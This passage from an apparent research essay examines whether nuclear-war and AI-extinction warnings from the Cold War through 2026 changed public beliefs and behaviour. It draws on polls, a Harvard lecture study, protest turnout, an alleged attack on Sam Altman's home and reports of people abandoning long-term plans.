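Fiske's explanation is simpler. She found that the average American thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely, expected to die if there was one, seldom worried about it and did nothing. In one local survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying, believed she couldn't change the odds, and went on with her normal life. Some people thought the friend was brave, and others thought she was in denial.

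Most people do little about any political issue, even one that frightens nobody, beyond voting, if they vote at all, so their inaction on nuclear weapons needs no special explanation. Fiske adds that this inaction wasn't irrational if people were right that one citizen could make hardly any difference. She warns that researchers and activists who think about nuclear war every day may assume that everyone else secretly shares their alarm.

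If the public is numb, as Sandman and Valenti argued, a more horrifying film makes things worse, as the strong hypothesis from research on fear predicts. If people are uninvolved, as Fiske argued, a film isn't enough by itself but may still help by keeping the subject in the news. Fiske recommended keeping it there and combining frightening messages with actions that people believe would work and are able to take. The rise in people's intentions after *The Day After* supports her view, though the hopelessness that Schofield and Pavelchak recorded is some support for Sandman and Valenti. In-depth interviews with a representative sample might have settled the question, but Fiske knew of none.

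Her review also cites some of the most direct evidence about felt responsibility, a 1983 study by Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw that compared anti-nuclear activists with survivalists, who prepare shelters and store food. Activists thought people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one. They blamed governments for the danger, but thought citizens could and should be responsible for preventing it. Survivalists thought people could survive a war but not prevent it, and they held historical forces responsible rather than governments or citizens.

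Both groups thought nuclear war was a serious possibility and acted on that belief, but only the activists tried to change policy. A story that makes war seem more likely could therefore lead one person to attend a campaign meeting and another to stock up on food, depending on what they think is possible. The study doesn't show whether people become activists because they feel responsible or come to feel responsible by spending time with other activists.

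### What happened when the fear faded

Boyer's history shows that anti-nuclear activism was generally strongest when fear was greatest, which is evidence against the idea that fear makes people give up. From 1954 to 1963, Americans lived through air-raid drills, the Cuban missile crisis and reports of radioactive strontium in milk. They also read and watched many apocalypse stories, such as *On the Beach*, a novel and film in which the last people alive, in Australia, choose suicide over death from radiation.

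At a cabinet meeting in December 1959, Eisenhower's civil defence director complained that the film produced "a feeling of utter hopelessness". The State Department and the United States Information Agency warned in an analysis that the film might lead audiences towards "radical solutions" instead of practical, safeguarded disarmament. Both concerns are now among the main arguments against AI apocalypse stories.

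Neither fear came true widely enough to stop reform. In late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to nuclear tests. In 1961 a new movement called Women Strike for Peace quickly organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in 60 cities. In September 1963 the Senate ratified a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. Boyer doesn't credit *On the Beach* with any of this. But in a decade full of such stories, many people worked for a limited reform and got it.

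Then the movement collapsed. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965, only 16 per cent did. In a 1969 poll that let people name two or three problems, only 2 per cent mentioned nuclear war.

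The danger had not shrunk as much as public concern about it. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and both sides built more powerful weapons. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty "an arms-control disaster", though he conceded that it might have been an "ecological blessing". The treaty had dealt with radioactive fallout, the harm people could already see, and as concern about fallout faded, so did concern about the larger danger. This fits Price's view that worries about present and future harms can reinforce each other, but it also means a successful reform can weaken support for the next one.

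Boyer gives several other reasons for the decline. Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical wonders. Nuclear strategy became a specialist subject that even well-informed citizens found hard to follow, and the theory of deterrence gave people reason to think the weapons would never be used. Above all, the Vietnam War gave activists something more immediate to oppose. At a July 1966 board meeting of SANE, the leading test-ban group, nuclear disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise about Vietnam. Student radicals tended to assume that the government's experts were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war.

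He thinks psychic numbing is an illuminating idea but can't explain these changes by itself. If people had been numb ever since Hiroshima, they wouldn't have marched in 1961, stopped after 1963 and started again around 1980. A defender of the idea could answer that people always want to stop thinking about the bomb and that the treaty gave them an excuse, but that would mean reassurance, rather than terror, made them disengage.

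The same pattern appeared in the 1980s. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell reports that the sense of imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already declining when *The Day After* came out. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982. Fear may not have caused the activism in either period, since weapons tests and crises could have produced both the fear and the activism. But the history is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of the end of the world mainly discourages people from acting.

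### The president as viewer

Even if *The Day After*, which 100 million people watched, had little effect on the public's views, it may have influenced Reagan, who had the power to act on it. He wrote in his memoirs that the film "left me greatly depressed" and made him determined to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles. The film may have contributed to the treaty, but this sequence of events doesn't show that it did.

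The connection between the film and the 1987 treaty is weak. According to Overpeck, Reagan responded to the film by speeding up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles that he had announced in March 1983, eight months before the broadcast. He also went ahead with deploying new American missiles in Europe, because he thought they would push the Soviets back into negotiations. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy. The treaty came four years later, after a change of leadership in Moscow. Reagan's memoirs came later still, when he had good reason to describe a steady path towards peace.

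There is no good reason, however, to doubt that the film upset Reagan, and it may have strengthened a view he already held. Research on fear suggests that frightened people respond best when they can do something about the danger, as he could. But he wanted a shield against missiles, while freeze campaigners wanted fewer weapons, which shows that even a leader who takes a story seriously may draw a different lesson from the one its admirers hoped for.

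If apocalypse stories work mainly by influencing leaders, surveys of the public will miss their most important effects. Campaigners would then have a reason to show films privately to leaders, but this wouldn't show that the stories make ordinary people feel more responsible.

### The research since the Cold War

Researchers largely dropped the subject after the Cold War. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) searched two databases for their review, *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, and found 256 suitable articles from 1987 to January 2024. Most appeared around the end of the Cold War or after 2020. Researchers published about five times as many articles on emotions and climate change in just 15 years. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, Kause says she had studied risk for ten years without coming across the topic of nuclear risk in her field.

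The quality of the work is uneven. Only 57 of the articles used samples that represented the general population, nine studied activists, ten used tested scales to measure what people did, and just four were preregistered. Most of the 483 authors wrote only one article on the subject, so other researchers have checked few of the findings.

Research questions have also changed, and recent studies, mostly by political scientists, ask more often whether people would approve of using nuclear weapons than what would lead people to campaign against them. Psychic numbing now often means a failure to respond to the number of deaths. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans and lists this numbing among the mechanisms that increase support for nuclear strikes. Lifton worried that numb people would do nothing to stop a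 war, but these results suggest that they might also support starting one.

Researchers could use the release of a major film about AI to repeat Schofield and Pavelchak's survey with a better design. They would need to first survey people months before the release, before the publicity began, and survey the same people again a year later.

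## What the public did after AI warnings from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the public has heard a series of warnings about AI from people who build or study it. The *Statement on AI Risk* came out in May 2023, Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, and a much louder wave of warnings followed in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an essay from the following month, says of the reaction, "The belief rose on cue. The behaviour did not." If that is right, the warnings strengthened the early links between a story and a person's conduct but did not change the last one. Polls can test the claim about belief fairly easily. The claim about behaviour is harder to test because people can act in many ways, and the essay's most exact measure is the size of one march.

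### Three weeks in September

The best-known bill of the period came before the warnings. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation to ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models. In an essay published three days later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the speed and direction of AI development required "extreme caution".

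Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", and that executives who chose sensible-sounding words for the press expressed fear in private. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the announcement drew more than 125 million views.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) spread his estimate worldwide. Hubinger was talking about the next decade. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* adds two points that the headline left out: he thought the risk from existing models was low, and he said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express' *'AI could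 kill all humans'* points out that the figure was his own, not the company's.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that companies should slow the rate at which their models gain new abilities. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk each endorsed the idea.

When a reporter asked President Trump on 11 September whether he was concerned about extinction, he said he wasn't, and that he was concerned about losing the AI race. Within days he was calling the fears a hoax. Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) praised him for it and compared the public mood to the Salem witch trials.

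Sanders spoke at a forum in Washington alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. According to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, Sanders urged Trump to agree a pause with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and compared such talks to Reagan's with Gorbachev. Sanders and Casar formally unveiled their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. By early December it had not become law, and Casar was calling for a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

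### Did belief rise?

The table shows how pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI. Its sources are YouGov; *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which quotes the July 2023 result; Yahoo/YouGov (2025); Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026); The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which reports POLITICO's survey; and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

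| Date | Pollster | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | How concerned do you feel over "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| July 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute (voters) | Do you agree with the sentence in the *Statement on AI Risk*? | 70% agreed |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
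| May–June 2026 | The Argument (voters) | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for POLITICO | How great is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| October 2026 | Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |

The YouGov and Yahoo/YouGov entries quote the pollsters' own words, and the others paraphrase the question.

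These results range from 27 to 70 per cent, and most of the variation probably comes from the wording. Suppose Ruth, the school secretary, thinks there is one chance in ten that AI will kill everyone. She could truthfully tell POLITICO that the risk was moderate, tell YouGov that she was very concerned, and tell Yahoo that AI was not very likely to destroy humanity. Her first two answers would count her as a believer and the third as a sceptic, even though she hadn't changed her mind.

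This makes it hard to say that the September warnings raised belief. SmarterArticles compares POLITICO's 63 per cent with Yahoo's 53 per cent from the previous October, but only POLITICO's poll let people choose "moderate risk". If only those who told POLITICO that the risk was significant (20 per cent) or that destruction was almost certain (17 per cent) count as believers, belief fell from 53 per cent to 37. Townhall's evidence for a "sea change" is weaker still, since it compares POLITICO's question about extinction with a December 2025 poll about data centres.

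The closest thing to a repeated survey question about extinction suggests that concern did not rise. In 2026, YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. That was five points lower than the figure for AI alone in April 2023, a month before the *Statement on AI Risk*, even though anyone worried about extinction from AI should also have been worried about extinction from a technology. The general question may have brought AI to mind less readily, which could explain some of the difference.

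Questions that pollsters have repeated word for word are about AI in general, and they give a mixed picture:

- The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent by mid-2026, according to SmarterArticles.
- Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then went back up to 39 per cent in 2026.
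- Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI". In April 2025, 69 per cent said no, and in March 2026, 74 per cent did.

Concern about AI was therefore widespread well before September 2026, and the warnings may have added less to it than the headlines implied. The concern also extends beyond the United States. Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. The share who saw at least a moderate risk ranged from 55 to 65 per cent, according to IrtaFax's Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

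Trump's dismissal may have influenced his own side. In mid-September, 34 per cent of people who had voted for him in 2024 saw a significant risk or near-certain destruction, compared with 43 per cent of those on the other side. A month later, 24 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats told Ipsos that the risk was high. The gap grew from 9 points to 16, but the two polls used different questions and compared different groups, so this is only weak evidence of an effect.

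People's answers were also inconsistent. In the Yahoo survey, 53 per cent thought AI would probably destroy humanity, but only 47 per cent thought its effect on humanity would be mostly negative. At least 6 per cent must therefore have expected AI to destroy humanity without rating its effect as mostly negative. Similarly, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24 per cent must have thought both likely. Levy's point about the Mayan calendar applies here too. Many of these people were probably expressing unease rather than making a forecast.

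### A lecture at Harvard

The Harvard study of March 2026 can show who changed their mind, which polls with different samples can't, but only for a small and unusual group. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results together.

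About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range.

| Knowledge of the subject beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
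|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their answers most and became more confident in them. They may have learned something, or they may have found the argument easier to accept because they hadn't heard the replies to it. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people.

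For this question, participants were told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who answers 70 per cent on that assumption may believe that intervention would work very well, so a high estimate doesn't show fatalism. As participants' estimates rose, the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority also rose, from 73 to 85 per cent.

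But they had chosen to spend an evening on a talk with that title, and 93 per cent of them already agreed to some extent that the risk should be a priority. When a student association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40 per cent agreed. Another 40 people filled in the survey before the event but not afterwards. Some may have been in a hurry, but anyone who found the talk unbearable or ridiculous would also be missing from the results. The survey measured beliefs and priorities but didn't ask what people intended to do, so it provides no evidence about action.

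### One of the top two issues

The Argument, an American magazine, ran the most useful poll on how important voters consider AI as an issue, surveying 3,008 registered voters. Jain reports that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

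Those figures can also be used to compare voters who thought extinction likely with everyone else, which Jain doesn't do. If 25 of the 27 per cent who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues, about 2 per cent of all voters thought extinction likely and included it. That is about 7 per cent of the people who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. Rounding makes both numbers rough, but voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity seem to have been barely more likely to treat it as a leading issue.

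The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because a person can care a great deal about her third most important issue. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported an AP-NORC poll, taken as the midterms approached, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. For extinction in general, Coleman and colleagues found the same contrast between how important people rate the issue and how they rank it against others.

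SmarterArticles also cites AI's absence from the 16 worries in Gallup's March 2026 survey, in which health care ranked first. Respondents couldn't choose AI because Gallup didn't list it, so its absence doesn't show how much they worried about it.

More people see a high risk of other harms from AI than of extinction. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs and 54 per cent that it would increase inequality, compared with 33 per cent for extinction. This matches Hoes and Gilardi's experimental findings and makes it unlikely that three years of extinction warnings had crowded out concern about more immediate harms.

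### What people did

On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, one of the two groups that organised the march, called it the largest protest yet on AI safety. The turnout was equal to roughly one in 30,000 of London's nine million or so people. A pledge to march in Washington has also drawn little support, with about 1 per cent of the signatures it needs. Both have attracted far fewer people than the Women Strike for Peace demonstrations of 1961.

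However, the London march can't show that people failed to act on their beliefs in September, because it took place more than six months earlier and in a different country from most of the polls. A fair test would count the same kinds of action in the same place before and after a warning, including joining campaign groups, writing to legislators and attending public meetings. The organisers said each protest had been bigger than the last, which suggests that activism was small but growing.

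SmarterArticles also treats people's use of chatbots as a sign that their belief in the danger doesn't affect what they do. In the Yahoo survey, 58 per cent of adults had used a chatbot, and 85 per cent of those users found them helpful. But the warnings concern future systems, and Hubinger said that the risk from current ones was low. People can use a technology and sincerely worry about its harms, as a person who drives to work can want a carbon tax. Hubinger put the chance of everyone's death at more than one in ten while working for a company that builds AI. Some people also say that they are holding back, and in a Gallup survey 64 per cent planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible.

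Opposition to the data centres that run AI has become much more widespread than protest about extinction. In a December 2025 Navigator Research poll cited by Townhall, Americans split about equally between favouring data centres, opposing them and having no firm view. By October 2026 about two thirds opposed building new ones, and even more opposed having one in their own community. The questions differed, but the rise from about a third is probably too large for wording alone to explain. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, about 60 per cent of voters wanted limits on new data centres, whichever party they supported.

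This opposition reached election campaigns. Townhall, which thinks the backlash is silly, still calls support for data centres a clear political liability. It named Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, and Cait Conley, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, as politicians the issue could hurt. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from campaign funds backed by AI companies. Funds tied to OpenAI and Anthropic had by then spent more than $55 million on the 2026 races.

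Guardrails Action, a group that wants strong AI regulation, helped run that poll, and voters can tell a pollster that money matters to them and then vote as they always have. Election results wouldn't settle the matter either, because voters in November chose between candidates who differed on dozens of issues, and the industry's money went to both parties. Election results can show whether voters acted on AI only where the candidates disagreed about AI and little else, which is rare outside a local vote on a single data centre.

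Extinction warnings also don't deserve credit for the campaign against data centres. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as "two distinct channels of opposition". The economist Paul Krugman, in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI*, thinks that hostility to AI began with people who didn't want a data centre near their homes, and then broadened. People mention water and electricity bills, which have nothing to do with superintelligence. Still, fear of extinction and opposition to data centres grew at the same time. Between 2025 and September 2026, the share of Democrats who were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half to about two thirds. If talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, the effect was too weak to prevent this rise.

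### Why so few marched

Low salience is the best-supported explanation. Most people do little about any political issue, as Fiske said of nuclear weapons, and they do least about issues outside their top two or three. If only 6 per cent of voters rank AI that high, we should expect small marches. But this doesn't explain why salience is so low among people who think AI will probably kill everyone. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. He points out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make an exception for software and manufacturing, where AI is already in use.

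The September warnings also gave the public very little to do. Coxon ended by asking other AI researchers to consider whether they wanted to train a superintelligence without understanding its mind. Amodei addressed his proposal mainly to companies. Only the bill gave ordinary citizens something obvious to do, which was to ask their representatives to support it, but its sponsors unveiled it two weeks after the resignation. A fight over a data centre, by contrast, has a site, a planning decision and officials who live nearby. It offers both response efficacy and collective efficacy, and more people have joined in. But a data centre could also raise its neighbours' bills and spoil their views, so self-interest could explain the difference equally well.

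Distrust of the speakers is a less convincing explanation, though it was common. Only about half of POLITICO's respondents thought the AI leaders issuing warnings believed them. Science and Culture called the episode a "highly convenient panic" and quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thinks a constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real problems worse. Coxon seems to have expected this distrust. He wrote that the warnings were not a marketing stunt, and he told Axios that he had left after four months, before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

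But distrust should have weakened belief in the risk first, and most people still told POLITICO that there was at least a moderate risk. Distrust can also push people towards reform. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. People tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own, and this doubt was associated with wider support for government restrictions.

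A delayed public response is harder to rule out. Thirty-four days after Coxon resigned, SmarterArticles declared that "nothing happened," but the treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests came nine years after the fallout scare of 1954. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how much voters would punish Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. A similar shift over AI might need an accident, so waiting for one is a poor strategy for reformers.

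The remaining possibility is real disengagement. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, comes close to what the critics describe. Within a few sentences, he told the Associated Press about *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know." But his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, and someone can feel powerless about that without being influenced by a film.

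Most poll answers don't look like fatalism. In POLITICO's poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted to continue it. A fatalist would have no reason to want a pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards". A majority in the same poll thought that AI as capable as human experts should be built only once it had been shown to be safe, or never.

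Since 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk and 48 per cent wanted a pause, at least 15 per cent saw the risk but didn't choose the pause. Some of them may have given up. Others wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI even if that meant taking risks, as nearly half of Trump's voters did. POLITICO's data could help separate these groups. If the 17 per cent who think destruction almost certain are less likely to want a pause than the 26 per cent who see a moderate risk, that would suggest fatalism.

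People who want a pause are still asking someone else to act. Respondents to the CBS poll thought that companies and the government shared responsibility for managing AI. That view is reasonable, but people who write to Congress every week would hold it, and so would people who had decided that the problem was no longer theirs. None of these polls asked whether citizens had any part in managing AI, so three years of surveys have measured the public's fear in detail but hardly measured how responsible people feel.

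## Cases of violence, withdrawal and distress

People who respond to the prospect of extinction by attacking someone or dropping out of college are too rare for polls to measure well. Most of the evidence about them comes from courts and journalists. It concerns what people do once they believe in the danger, which is the last step in the claim.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters three miles away. Nobody was hurt.

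The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) summarises the federal complaint, which alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, threw the device, and threatened to burn down the headquarters and kill anyone inside. He was allegedly carrying a document called "Your Last Warning", which called for the killing of AI executives and investors and asked others to join him. The document ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the complaint also quotes him on "our impending extinction".

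Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that the suspect faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, as well as federal charges. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. Later that month, a judge refused to release him, saying that he might be seriously mentally ill but that the court had to protect the public. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June police were investigating whether he had help.

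By July the case had not reached trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The defendant's lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack and was now receiving treatment.

If the prosecutors are right about his motive, Moreno-Gama had the opposite problem from Ruth, the school secretary who never wrote her letter. He believed in the danger, thought he could do something about it and saw doing so as his job. He lacked faith only in lawful ways of acting.

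His lawyer, however, blamed a mental health crisis for what he did and said that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, according to Newsday (2026). He had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. Both accounts could be partly true, since people in a psychotic state often build their fears out of whatever they have been reading. A trial may establish what he did and what he intended, but probably not whether he would have attacked someone else, or no one, if he had never read about AI.

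### Abrams's argument

In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that apocalyptic talk about AI makes such attacks more likely. She thinks that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and are therefore readier to support or commit extreme acts. Billet's survey is consistent with the claim about support, since people who thought the end was near were more willing to support extreme action. Abrams adds that ordinary ethical rules seem to stop applying in the last days. She finds the same pattern in Islamic State, in white supremacists who try to hasten society's collapse, and in Ted Kaczynski, who bombed people for nearly 20 years in the name of destroying modern technology.

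These comparisons are looser than they look. The white supremacists want a collapse, while people who fear AI want to prevent one. In the line Abrams quotes from his manifesto, Kaczynski calls the Industrial Revolution a disaster, which is a complaint about the past and present. Her closest parallel is the Zizians, a cult-like group that she links to six deaths. Its leader, Ziz LaSota, came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. But the dead include a landlord and a border patrol agent, so fear of AI can't easily explain who died.

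People also attack technology and companies for reasons other than fear of extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note that read "no data centers", according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. In another case, prosecutors accuse Chamel Abdulkarim of burning down a huge warehouse, and he has pleaded not guilty (Los Angeles Times, *He calls himself California's Luigi Mangione*, 2026). He complains about pay in a video of the fire, and he compared himself to Mangione, who has admitted killing the head of a health insurance company.

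Duffy reports that Moreno-Gama had mentioned Mangione too, discussing "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI. So he seems to have got the idea of killing executives from a murder that had nothing to do with AI, even if his fear came from writing about extinction.

Abrams wants AI's leaders to be open about risks but avoid "doomerism" and stick to facts. This is reasonable advice about tone, but it doesn't help someone who finds the facts terrifying. She quotes Dario Amodei in favour of sober, fact-based discussion, and he signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, a soberly worded warning about extinction.

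She is more persuasive about the executives' position. They warn of catastrophe but keep building because of competition, and a listener could conclude that if even the people in charge can't stop, a letter to Congress won't make them. That would weaken response efficacy without reducing fear. Companies would have to change what they do, or at least explain what could make them stop, because milder wording wouldn't fix the problem.

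### What the safety groups replied

Others blamed the AI safety movement more directly, and NonZero Newsletter collects several examples. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's posts and saw "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in effect that spreading such ideas "does have consequences". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, pointed to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Jason Wolfe, a colleague of Lehane's, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as doomers, though he took a kinder view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full.

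The safety groups immediately condemned the attack. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called it "utterly indefensible". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence is ineffective and would be immoral even if it worked. The moral argument matters because a reader told only that violence is ineffective might look for an exception.

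PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gives the fullest defence of speaking out. It argues that frightened people look for ways to act, and that the alternative to peaceful movements "is not silence" but isolated, desperate people with nobody to urge restraint. If the danger is real, staying silent also does nothing to remove it. The groups couldn't silence everyone anyway, since they don't control what Hinton, Altman or a stranger on X says about AI.

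PauseAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Moreno-Gama's case only partly supports it. He had joined the group's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there, but he didn't take the peaceful route open to him through its events and campaigns. The groups did urge restraint. PauseAI's moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. When he asked on the forum of another group, Stop AI, whether speaking about violence would get him banned, the group says it told him yes, and he stopped posting. If he is guilty, these warnings didn't prevent the attack, but nobody can count how many other people the same rules have deterred.

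The effect of violence on reform is also uncertain. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worries that it will discredit a peaceful movement. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that movements often produce a radical flank, whose outbursts can make the moderates look more credible. Even if an attack did help the moderates, that would not excuse it.

### People who stop saving

Journalists have also reported on people who gave up long-term plans. Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she was afraid that AI might kill her before she could graduate, according to Futurism. Nate Soares has stopped saving for retirement, as Tangermann reports in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*. So has Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic. He told a podcast that everything would look completely different by the time he was 60, according to Holistic News' *Are They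 Warning Us, or Selling Fear?*. His remark could express either hope or fear.

None of the three has given up on the problem. Blair went to work for the Center for AI Safety. Joshua Clymer, who took time off from Columbia (Marketplace, *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, 2023), went to the same organisation. Soares wrote a book and tours the country arguing for a treaty. They have withdrawn from saving for a pension or studying for a degree, but they put far more effort into AI policy or research than most people do.

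In a Business Insider report that the Chinese site Huxiu republished in October 2026, Rob Price describes a young AI safety researcher he calls Henry. Henry thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He has given up dating to concentrate on preventing this, and he gives a third of his income to AI safety charities. In his spare time he was building a shelter for himself and his family, with three years of food, and he later bought land in California for something more permanent.

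Henry resembles both the activists and the survivalists in Tyler and McGraw's study of nuclear war, since he seems to think people might prevent the disaster and might also survive it. His shelter doesn't show that he has given up on reform, because people can prepare for a disaster while still supporting efforts to prevent it.

Reports of a wider rush to remote land are much weaker. Cybernews' *Let's make AI way harder than it needs to be* says that some people are buying it in case AI spirals out of control, but names nobody. Wallstreetcn's *细思极恐！AI研究人员正在囤积枪支和农村土地* relays a claim by Philip Johnston, the founder of Starcloud, that AI researchers are hoarding guns and rural land at an exponential rate, but gives no figures. Il Foglio's *Apocalyptic and Buried* (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, is more specific. It reports that Anthropic staff use a private chat channel to swap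 advice on preparing for catastrophe.

Billionaires' bunkers are weak evidence of fear of AI. Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando* (2026) lists war, climate disasters and popular anger at the rich among the reasons for building them. It also repeats a 2017 estimate by Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have some kind of apocalypse insurance. He made that estimate long before chatbots were a common worry.

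Some departures are political acts. Coxon, for example, left Anthropic to warn people. Fortune (2026) counts his resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023. Another was a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

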